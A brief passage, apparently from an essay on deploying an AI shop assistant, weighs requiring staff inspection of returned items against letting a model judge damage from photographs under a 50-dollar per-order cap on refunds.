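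The two sides disagree more about a rule like "refund only items that arrived damaged". A hard version would pay nothing until an employee had inspected the returned lamp, which is slow and may cost more than the lamp is worth. A model that judges damage from photographs will make mistakes, but a 50-dollar limit on each order caps the loss from any one of them. As models improve, the shop can leave more of these judgements to the assistant without changing the limit.
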